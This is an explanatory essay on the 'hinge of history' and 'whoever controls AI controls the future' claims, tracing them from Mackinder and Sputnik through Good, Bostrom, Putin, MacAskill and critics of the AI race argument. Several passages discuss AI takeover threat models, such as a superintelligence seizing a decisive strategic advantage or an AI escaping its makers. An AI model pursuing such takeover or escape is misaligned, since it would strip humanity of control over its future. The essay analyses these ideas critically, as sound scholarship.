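# AI as the hinge of history, and the claim that whoever controls AI controls the future: the arguments and their influence on policy

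## What do the two claims say, and where did they come from?

Two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) recur in philosophy, company statements and speeches by heads of government. The hinge-of-history claim is that people alive now have far more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. Those who make it today usually give AI as the reason. The control claim is that whoever leads in advanced AI, or controls it, will control everyone else's future. The race argument is the policy conclusion that many politicians and executives draw from the control claim, that their own side must reach advanced AI first and that anything that slows it down is dangerous.

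Many people believe both claims, but neither implies the other. Suppose an AI system escapes its makers and kills everyone. The people living just before that would have had enormous influence over the long-run future, so the hinge-of-history claim would be true of them, even though no company or government had gained control of the future. Or suppose one country uses AI to dominate the rest for eighty years, much as Britain dominated the oceans in the nineteenth century, and then loses its position. The control claim would be roughly right for those eighty years, but they might not determine what happens over the next thousand.

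### The six premises

The race argument leans on more assumptions than its short versions let on. In full it runs like this:

1. Transformative AI is near.
2. Its arrival fixes the long-run future.
3. The first to build it gains a lead that widens.
4. That lead becomes power over others.
5. The builder controls the AI and can keep control.
6. So one's own side must win.

"Transformative" AI in premise 1 means AI that changes economic and social life as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most writers have a more specific kind of AI in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI, and so it would advance rapidly from AGI to superintelligence.

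In a July 2026 copy of the AGI question list on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about 1,800 forecasters gave a combined forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a text conversation test, do school mathematics, pass a language-comprehension test and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", which must also program well and assemble a model car, the forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a much more demanding definition: AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people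 with a strong record in forecasting contests. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, a six- to eightfold increase each year. The gap between 2028 and 2050 exists partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress and partly because they define AGI differently. A machine that meets the easiest definition might do none of the things that premises 2 to 4 require.

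Premise 2 could come true through an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, or through value lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes fixed for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, ties each possibility to a worldview. On the "Time of Perils" view, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to hold back, and the danger will fall once wisdom catches up or people have spread to other planets. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some future invention will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. Only lock-in fits the control claim well, because it means somebody's values prevail, whereas nobody wins if humanity goes extinct.

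Public argument often treats premises 3 and 4 as one, although either could be true without the other. A laboratory could hold a growing lead in AI and use it only to sell subscriptions to the rest of the world, and a government could turn a small, temporary lead into a military victory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" covers both premises, because it means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The term is useful, but defining it does not show that any lead in AI would be that large.

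Premise 5 raises the questions of whether the machine will do what its builders intend and which people count as "the builder". A company's engineers, its chief executive, its government and a thief with a copy of the model could all have a claim, and control might pass from one to another. A country can win the race to build AI and find that only a few of its citizens control it, or that nobody does.

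Premises 1 to 5 do not quite establish the conclusion. It also requires believing that rule by one's own side would be better than the alternatives, that hurrying improves the odds of winning, and that no agreement with rivals could remove the need to win.

People differ in how much of this chain they accept. The hinge-of-history claim needs only premises 1 and 2. Someone who accepts those two but rejects premise 5 has a strong reason to want everyone to slow down, including their own country, because on that view whoever wins the race would suffer along with everyone else. The control claim rests on premises 3, 4 and 5, and premise 1 makes it urgent. It does not need premise 2, because fifty years under a foreign power would be bad enough even if that control were not permanent.

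A chain of premises is also less likely to hold than any single premise in it. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives premises 3, 4 and 5 the same figure, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability of all four together is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These numbers are illustrative, and they do not refute the race argument, since a 41% chance of domination by a rival would be an excellent reason to act. But they do affect which action to choose. The other 59% includes cases where all of these premises hold except the last, and the builder who hurried has made a powerful machine that nobody controls.

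### The Heartland and outer space

The control claim had its present form long before anyone applied it to computers. In 1919 the British geographer Halford Mackinder published *Democratic Ideals and Reality*, a book about the settlement that should follow the First World War. Mackinder called Europe, Asia and Africa together the World-Island, and its vast interior, which ships could not reach, the Heartland. He wanted the Allied statesmen to be reminded, while they talked with the defeated enemy, that "Who rules East Europe commands the Heartland", that whoever ruled the Heartland commanded the World-Island, and that "Who rules the World-Island commands the World."

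In each line, one kind of position leads to a larger one, as in premise 4 for AI. Mackinder also held something like premise 3. He thought that an established industry, which he called a "Going Concern", could outweigh most natural advantages. The Lancashire cotton trade had little in its favour beyond coal and a damp climate, but it was large and could best afford to cut prices, so it had kept its markets for a century by momentum. His own history, however, shows the limits of momentum. He wrote that Britain prospered because its industry had started before it had competitors. From 1878 Germany used tariffs, state railways and organised credit to build a rival, and within about thirty years the two were on course for a collision.

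Mackinder's remedy, less famous than his rhyme, was a tier of independent states between Germany and Russia, so that neither could organise the region against the rest. He thought this was a precondition for a League of Nations, and he did not want Britain to take the Heartland itself. He also doubted that the Allies could keep Germany down by denying it raw materials. By his account, Prussia's efforts to get round Napoleon's limit of 42,000 men on its army produced the modern short-service national army.

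Mackinder wrote the book to sway the British delegation at Versailles, but there is little evidence that he succeeded, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's centennial appreciation, *Sir Halford Mackinder's Democratic Ideals and Reality* (2020). His formula became widely known during the Second World War. He had meant it as a warning against letting any one power dominate, but, as the New Statesman recounts, a propaganda short by the director Frank Capra told American cinemagoers that it was Hitler's "step-by-step plan for world conquest". The idea that he had inspired Hitler dismayed Mackinder, who was by then in his eighties, but it also made him sought after. A publisher reissued the book in 1942, and *Foreign Affairs* asked for his thoughts on the coming peace.

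A similar claim was next made about space, after the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. George Reedy, staff director of the Democratic Policy Committee, sent a memo to Lyndon Johnson, the party's leader in the Senate. In the memo, which The Space Review quotes, Reedy wrote that "the race for control of the universe has started" and that the nation that conquered outer space would dominate the world of the future. He added that the issue was very good politics for Johnson and the Democrats.

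Johnson took the advice. On 7 January 1958, two days before President Eisenhower's State of the Union message, he told the Democratic senators that an "urgent race" for outer space had begun, and that it mattered more than the race for ballistic missiles. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a history from Cornell University Press, quotes him as saying the winners would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth". In *Space Control and National Security*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's chief of staff similarly argued that control of space would be to the late twentieth century what control of the seas had been for ages and control of the air had recently become.

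But only a week after his speech, according to the LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025), Johnson told broadcasters on 14 January that he wanted both more weapons and a United Nations effort to control space. Later that month he welcomed an exchange agreement with the Soviet Union as a first step toward cooperation in space. The same belief about the value of space could support both a race to control it and an effort to keep any one country from controlling it.

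The belief has not been borne out, and no state has since gained anything like total control over the earth from orbit. *Eisenhower for Our Time* explains that most of those who worried about Sputnik in 1957 had a more practical fear, that a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. But the United States was not appreciably behind in missiles either. Soviet rockets had to be powerful because Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturise their instruments, and their warheads did not yet fit inside the nose cone. The US Army launched an American satellite, Explorer I, on 31 January, little more than three weeks after Johnson's speech. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whom the book cites, goes further and argues that most Americans never panicked. On his account, politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some sincerely and some because Sputnik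 had made Eisenhower vulnerable, while the defense industry and scientists saw a chance of more government money.

This does not show that the control claim is false of AI. Johnson did not explain why a lead in space would help the leading country get further ahead. People who make the control claim about AI do explain why a lead would grow in this way, using an argument that is about sixty years old.

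### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had already supposed in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would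 be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage almost always leave out two of Good's ideas. One is the first sentence of the paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The other is a condition he attached to the remark about the last invention, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Today's race argument includes a version of the first idea but often omits the second. Good, however, wanted the machine built soon for the sake of mankind. The explosion he described would give machines a lead over people. It would give one country a lead over another only if the country that set it off kept the results to itself for long enough to matter. Premise 1 has also been wrong before, since Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine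 would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

The phrase "hinge of history" came from moral philosophy, and at first it had little to do with AI. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, the most dangerous period would be over and their descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that it now seemed fairly likely that there were no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, a civilisation lasting billions of years could begin only here,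 and "we could blow it, we could end it".

MacAskill, who collects these passages, observes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. He thinks the claim, as he interprets it, is quite unlikely to be true. The passages are also far from the present-day version. They do not mention AI, and they concern a period of several centuries, whereas the race argument tends to concern a period of years. The task they describe is to keep human history going, which is not a contest between countries and which people in any country could help with.

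Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined these ideas by identifying greater-than-human AI as the invention that would settle the future. Bostrom had earlier coined the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government, a dictatorship or a machine could be a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one way a singleton could arise. In MacAskill's summary, people build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. The improvement makes it better at improving itself, and in perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. It can then do as it likes with the human species and the resources of the accessible universe.

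Bostrom wrote that the "first superintelligence might well get a decisive strategic advantage" and that "its goals would then determine how humanity's cosmic endowment will be used", meaning all the resources in the universe that humanity could reach. His argument combines the hinge-of-history claim with the control claim and bases both on Good's intelligence explosion, which could let the first superintelligence take control of everything and keep it.

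In Bostrom's sentence, however, the "whoever" is a machine. The superintelligence's goals decide the future, and they are its makers' goals only if the makers have managed to control it and give it their values. A government that takes the book as a reason to race has to add premise 5 itself and drop some of Bostrom's caution. He gave human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, allowed that it might come considerably sooner or much later, and wrote "might well" where later users of the argument tend to write "will".

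### Putin's open lesson

The best-known statement of the control claim came three years after *Superintelligence*, when Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, spoke to schoolchildren. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he held a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region, north-east of Moscow. More than a million pupils were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), and WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* describes a live video link to 16,000 selected schools. The event was about choosing a career. The pupils watched videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine, and Putin invited them to write essays on what Russia would be like in the 2040s and 2050s.

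His opening remarks were about competition. He told the pupils that some countries had far larger populations than Russia, and that some had technology and administrative tools "much more effective than ours". He said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty. The opening address does not include his remarks on AI, which the press published in several English translations with slightly different wording but the same meaning.

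Putin said that AI was the future of all humankind and that it brought colossal opportunities along with threats that were hard to predict. He then made his famous claim: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took this wording from the state-funded broadcaster RT. The claim is premise 4, but Putin did not explain how leadership in AI would turn into rule, except perhaps in a prediction about drones. AAP's *Putin* (2017) reports him saying that future wars would be fought with drones, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender".

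He also said that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and that Russia would be ready to share its know-how with other nations, the news agency AP (2017) reported in *Putin*. In GantNews's fuller account, he said that no particular "pair of hands" should achieve a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its AI with other countries, as it already did with its "atomic and nuclear technology".

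That promise is probably not worth much. Putin had just told his audience that other countries had better technology, and a state that expects to trail has an obvious interest in the principle that leading countries should share. The nuclear comparison is another reason for doubt, because Russia builds power reactors abroad under contract and does not hand out weapon designs. Sharing AI on that model would look a lot like an export business, with the most dangerous part held back.

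Even so, Putin's remarks as a whole do not amount to the race argument. He said that the leader in AI would rule, but concluded that no one should hold a monopoly. Most of the coverage focused on domination instead. WIRED introduced the lesson as "tips on planetary domination", and Meyer noted within days that some "more excitable outlets" had reported it as a Russian plan to take over the world.

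## Are we living at the most influential time in history?

Premise 2 of the race argument is that the arrival of transformative AI fixes the long-run future. The two views that could support it, the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In, both require more than they seem to. As MacAskill points out, the Time of Perils view needs more than a high risk of extinction today. A later century with even higher risk may matter more than this one, and if the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity probably has no long future to protect. People alive now must also be able to reduce the risk, or knowing about it won't help them decide how to act.

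The Value Lock-In view is more extreme. On this view, a graph of how much influence people have at each point over the next million years would spike at about the present day and then stay almost flat, because nearly everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century. MacAskill calls this "an astonishing claim to make". Even if lock-in is technically possible, the view is correct only if it happens about now.

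### What counts as influence

MacAskill replaces the vague word "important" with "influentialness". A time's influentialness is how much expected good a person living then can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Under this definition, influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential, even if they chose not to. Influence also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer's choices could have shaped the whole human future, but they had no way of finding that out, they lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time without being influential.

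Premise 2 describes a pivotal event. The hinge-of-history claim, in MacAskill's sense, also requires that people alive now understand the event well enough to improve its outcome. If AI is going to determine the future but nobody has any idea how to steer it, premise 2 is true and the hinge-of-history claim is false.

He chose this definition to help answer whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Compared with a future of billions of years, a delay of two centuries is negligible, so waiting looks better unless today's opportunities are exceptional. He therefore tests the bold claim that people alive today are among the most influential (the top million, say) out of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, whereas Parfit had spoken only of the next few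 centuries.

### The odds against it

MacAskill's first argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, which is that before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland, and the same method gives a starting probability, or prior, of being among the most influential people ever.

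The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. At a billion people per century, well below today's level, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. If humanity settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people around each, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is 10⁻¹⁸, about the chance of drawing a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million.

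Evidence can raise a low prior by an amount that depends on its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive", and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives about 3. The arguments for the Time of Perils and for Value Lock-In are informal and concern events that haven't happened yet, and MacAskill saw no reason to count them as millions of times stronger than a decent clinical trial.

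A claim with a low prior can still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet when someone deals the cards face up we readily believe what we see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill calls such an outcome "fishy", meaning that it is unlikely and that a fairly plausible alternative would explain it. If we conclude that we live at the hinge of history, the alternative explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones. People who want the world to take extinction risk more seriously, among whom MacAskill includes himself, also have a motive to overstate it.

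His best example of the first bias comes from China in the third century BC, when Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other states. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," Li Si told him. He warned that if the king didn't act quickly, the rival lords would recover and form an alliance, and nobody would ever be able to subdue them. This is very close to the race argument. Li Si was right that the moment mattered, since Qin did unify China and the idea of a unified empire lasted for two millennia. But the dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, so his own side benefited for less time than he expected.

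In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the blog post from which his chapter grew, MacAskill used this kind of history to estimate how much weight to give evidence of living at the hinge. People during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have found seemingly good evidence that they lived at the hinge. If only one century in a hundred would produce such evidence falsely, the evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 to at most about one in 1,000. All things considered, his own probability at the time was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he described as "very made-up and very unstable". He had the impression that many people who shared his concern for the distant future would have said more than 30%.

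### Which prior?

MacAskill's argument depends almost entirely on the prior, which is what most of his critics attacked. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen noticed that MacAskill had built humanity's survival into the claim. If we knew the claim was true, we would know that humanity was going to last for a very long time, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit meant almost the reverse, since for him the hinge was a time when humanity's survival was in doubt.

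Mogensen's repair is to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, and to leave the actual number open. That changes the calculation. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, counted in millions. If N were known to be n, the chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/n. Since nobody knows N, the right prior is the average of 1/n over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

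Pr = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The correct prior for the claim as Mogensen states it is his, E(1/N), which averages 1/N over the possible populations. Working out the expected population first and dividing one by it gives 1/E(N), which can be very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation. In that case N is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1.3 in 100,000, to Mogensen's prior. The other possibilities can only add to that. Now suppose that in the remaining 90% of cases there are a trillion trillion people to come. The expected population is still close to a trillion trillion, so 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion, which is thirteen orders of magnitude smaller than Mogensen's prior.

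But this doesn't make the claim likely. Getting from 1.3 in 100,000 to one in ten still takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500. The 10% extinction risk is also an assumption, and a much lower risk would give a much lower prior. However, the prior is much higher if we count generations instead of individuals. Only a million people can be in the top million, so even in a last generation of 7.7 billion, most people won't be. But a last generation has no later competitors, so a 10% chance that ours is the last means a prior of at least 10% that it is the most influential generation from now on.

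MacAskill had partly anticipated the point. In March 2020 he added a correction to the post, clarifying that his prior was conditional on how long civilisation lasts and that he was testing the combined claim that this is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. Anyone who thinks that we live in a time of perils and will probably get through it must consider that combined claim fairly likely. Mogensen's correction barely raises its probability, because nearly all of his 1.3 in 100,000 comes from scenarios in which nobody lives after us.

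Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, objected to the prior on other grounds in a reply under the post. Extinction and lock-in can happen only once, so he thought that earlier centuries should get more of the probability. He used Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. If we measure history in lives instead of years, the next century is about a twentieth of the human past, and the chance is about 5%. A variant of the rule gives 2.5%. From there, ordinary evidence could easily push the figure above 10%.

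MacAskill answered that a rule of this kind gives silly results for other superlatives. Under it, the first human being would assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who will ever live, even knowing that billions more were coming. The result also depends on whether we start counting from the origin of our species, the first cities or the first computers. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent another from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method would make us almost certain, whatever the evidence, that neither extinction nor lock-in will happen next century.

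I think Ord is right about that last point. The base-rate argument isn't much use for deciding whether we are at a hinge if it could never let us recognise a real one. But his figures of 2.5% and 5% are estimates of the probability that a decisive event happens, not of whether anyone alive could influence it.

### From 1600 to today

In his second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future should have acted directly or passed their money on to us. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed in piles of straw. They had no idea how long humanity might last, and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. They also thought slavery and the torture of heretics were proper, so they would have favoured projects that we now find appalling. Someone in 1970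 was less far behind us, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the philosophical study of future populations barely existed before Parfit's 1984 book.

So influence has grown because knowledge has grown. Knowledge will probably keep growing, so people in later centuries should be better placed than we are to influence the future. If they come to see our moral views as we see those of 1600, some of our best-intentioned efforts may even be doing harm.

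Mogensen finds it surprising that we could have more influence than people in 1600, because causes come before their effects and those people shaped everyone who came after them, including us. The explanation must lie in MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing. Whatever people in 1600 achieved by changing what later generations could do counts as investment, so it doesn't count towards their influence.

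Mogensen doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between spending and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment. But he treats shaping lasting values, for example through religious institutions, as spending when he says it may have been an exception to the rule that people in 1600 had little direct influence. If a merchant in 1600 had endowed a college to teach religious tolerance, it isn't obvious which category that would belong in. The natural solution would be to call anything done for the sake of the distant future an investment, but that would make everything MacAskill's altruists want to do an investment and leave no spending to compare it with.

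Even if the line is clear, a person deciding whether to wait also needs to know how spending compares with investing today. If the returns to both have risen together since 1600, the upward trend in what spending can achieve is no reason to wait. Mogensen's objection seems to me decisive against using the trend as a guide to when to give money away. It is weaker against the simpler point that we are still learning a great deal about AI and ethics, which makes this a bad time to take an irreversible decision.

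### An early, crowded and fast-growing civilisation

The present is unusual in ways that don't depend on any theory of AI, and MacAskill thinks two of them should raise our estimate of its influence a good deal. One is that everyone lives on one planet. A single disaster could therefore reach the whole species, a given sum of money is a larger share of all money than it would be if people lived on many planets, and one person can talk to nearly anyone else almost instantly, which would be impossible across a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide.

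The other is the speed of growth. The world economy has been growing by around 3.5% a year, and it can't keep doing so for long on a cosmic timescale. At even 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If particular inventions decide the future, people are most likely to come across them during a period of rapid invention. MacAskill considered this the best argument against his view.

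Both considerations apply to a long period, though. Humanity might stay on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the solar system could send messages between its settlements within hours. Fast growth could continue for centuries. This makes it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but it doesn't show that they are the people alive in the 2020s. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces influence as MacAskill defines it.

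Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to narrow the period down. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021), he admits that he doubted such claims for years, probably mainly because they seemed wild. He argues that the less exciting alternatives are wild too. Even if humanity starts to spread through the galaxy only 100,000 years from now, people alive today would be among the first of a vast number of people, living in the brief interval when a nearly lifeless galaxy starts to fill up.

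Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, had similarly argued that early times in human history could be especially influential. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the chance that a random one of them would be among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Anyone who believes in that enormous future has already accepted this coincidence. If influence belongs mostly to early people, the chance that one of them is also among the million most influential is one in 100,000. Much of the apparent improbability of living at the hinge of history is therefore the improbability of living so early, and a person who can't accept that should doubt the enormous future first.

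Karnofsky's argument that this century is unusual, and not just this era, depends on AI. *The "most important century" blog post series* describes a loop that he thinks drove most of economic history, in which more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more children. AI that could automate science and technology would restore it, since extra resources would buy more AI systems and so produce more ideas. He thought such AI would more likely than not arrive this century, in which case a very unfamiliar future could follow soon afterwards.

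The case for this century in particular therefore depends on premise 1 and on the loop running fast. Karnofsky's conclusion is also much less warlike than his title might suggest. He writes that many possible actions could make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to tell which. He issued a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action. The debate was never purely academic, since he credits much of his thinking to conversations with a few people, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

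### How long would the danger last?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable, whereas people who think the risk is high usually infer that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. His simplest model, which comes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the world is then v(1 − r)/r. This is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

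If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v/r, the expected value of this century and all those that might follow it. The product of the two is f × v, because r cancels out. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter in the same proportion.

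Thorstad then tries two assumptions that favor the pessimist. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 50,000 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2%, but 4.5 when it is 20%. If value stays constant but the cut applies to every future century as well, it is worth only five-ninths of a century at the pessimist's 20% risk.

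The pessimist's case is stronger if the danger soon passes. In Thorstad's model of the Time of Perils, risk stays high for some number of centuries and then drops for good. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% ever after, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. But if the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about 0.4 centuries. The pessimist therefore needs the risk to fall very far and fairly soon, and Thorstad doesn't think the evidence for such a fall is good. He allows that reducing the risk may still be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

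Settling other planets is one of the usual reasons to expect risk to fall. It would protect humanity from an asteroid, but MacAskill notes that it would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which accounts for almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate. The risk from AI would fall only if people learned to manage AI and kept managing it for thousands of years. That starts to resemble the lasting control in the Value Lock-In view, so the two views are less independent than they first appear.

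### MacAskill changes his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his view considerably. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years and that an intelligence explosion would soon follow. He had reorganised his research around AI as a result.

He gave two main reasons, one of them about method. His earlier scepticism had come from what forecasters call the outside view, which assumes that broad trends will continue and that the present is nothing special. People who take the inside view try to work out how the particular system behaves. He had informally kept score since writing his post, and he thought the inside view had better predicted the spread of coronavirus, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

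His other reason was better evidence about AI. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and researchers had documented rapid gains in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He also had an argument that identifies a particular decade, which the facts about growth and planets could not do. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so progress should be unusually fast while it happens.

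The scorekeeping is the weaker of the two. MacAskill said he wished he had done it more formally, and it is easy to remember the forecasts that came true. He also acknowledged that superforecasters tend not to share his new views. The evidence on AI progress since then mostly supports him, since the length of task AI can complete was still doubling every few months in early 2026. But the successful predictions he listed all concerned the following months or years, while the hinge-of-history claim is about what will still matter in thousands or millions of years. His reasons support premise 1 and the idea that change will be fast, but they do much less to support premise 2's additional claim that the results will be permanent.

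Rapid change may even make a period less influential. MacAskill asks his listeners to imagine a century of technological change packed into ten years while people still think at their usual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, believed that with so little time the American government would probably have acted more aggressively. By MacAskill's definition, such a decade could be the most pivotal in history without being the most influential, if the people in charge had no time to understand their choices. He recommends slowing the intelligence explosion.

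The low prior no longer seems enough to dismiss the hinge-of-history claim, and the claim's most prominent critic has stopped relying on it. There is a fairly strong case that the next few centuries will be unusually influential. The argument that AI will settle the whole future within the next few years depends on whether anyone, human or machine, could make their control last, which cannot be determined from base rates or growth curves. Even a small chance may be enough to act on. When MacAskill still put the probability as low as 0.1%, he thought it plausible that people should devote significant resources to whatever would be best if the claim were true.

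## Could the leader in AI outgrow or overpower everyone else?

Premises 3 and 4 of the race argument are that whoever builds transformative AI first gains a lead that widens, and that the lead becomes power over others. If both are true, the builder would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world. A government, company or machine with that advantage might still not take over, because it could hold back out of caution or principle, or attack and fail.

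A leader could get such an advantage in two main ways. It could build weapons that nobody can resist, or its economy could keep outgrowing everyone else's until the others hardly matter.

### What a lead of a few months would have to deliver

If an AI can improve itself from human level to superintelligence within weeks, a lead of a few months could be enough, because the leader would have a superintelligence before anyone else had started. It is harder to see how a short lead could be decisive if progress is more gradual. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, restates an argument he had made in 2019 that it still could be, and then explains why the argument was wrong. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.)

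The argument assumes a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that since that revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could plausibly have conquered the world. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Nobody managed to stay 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and imitators then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. In a soft takeoff, they might have only a few years to steal the important ideas from a single company.

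He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 new ideas a year, it is a year behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 a year, it is only about five weeks behind.

Kokotajlo compares the laboratories to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. The leading laboratory's lead would likewise stay constant in time if every laboratory kept all its discoveries secret. If the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into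 a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

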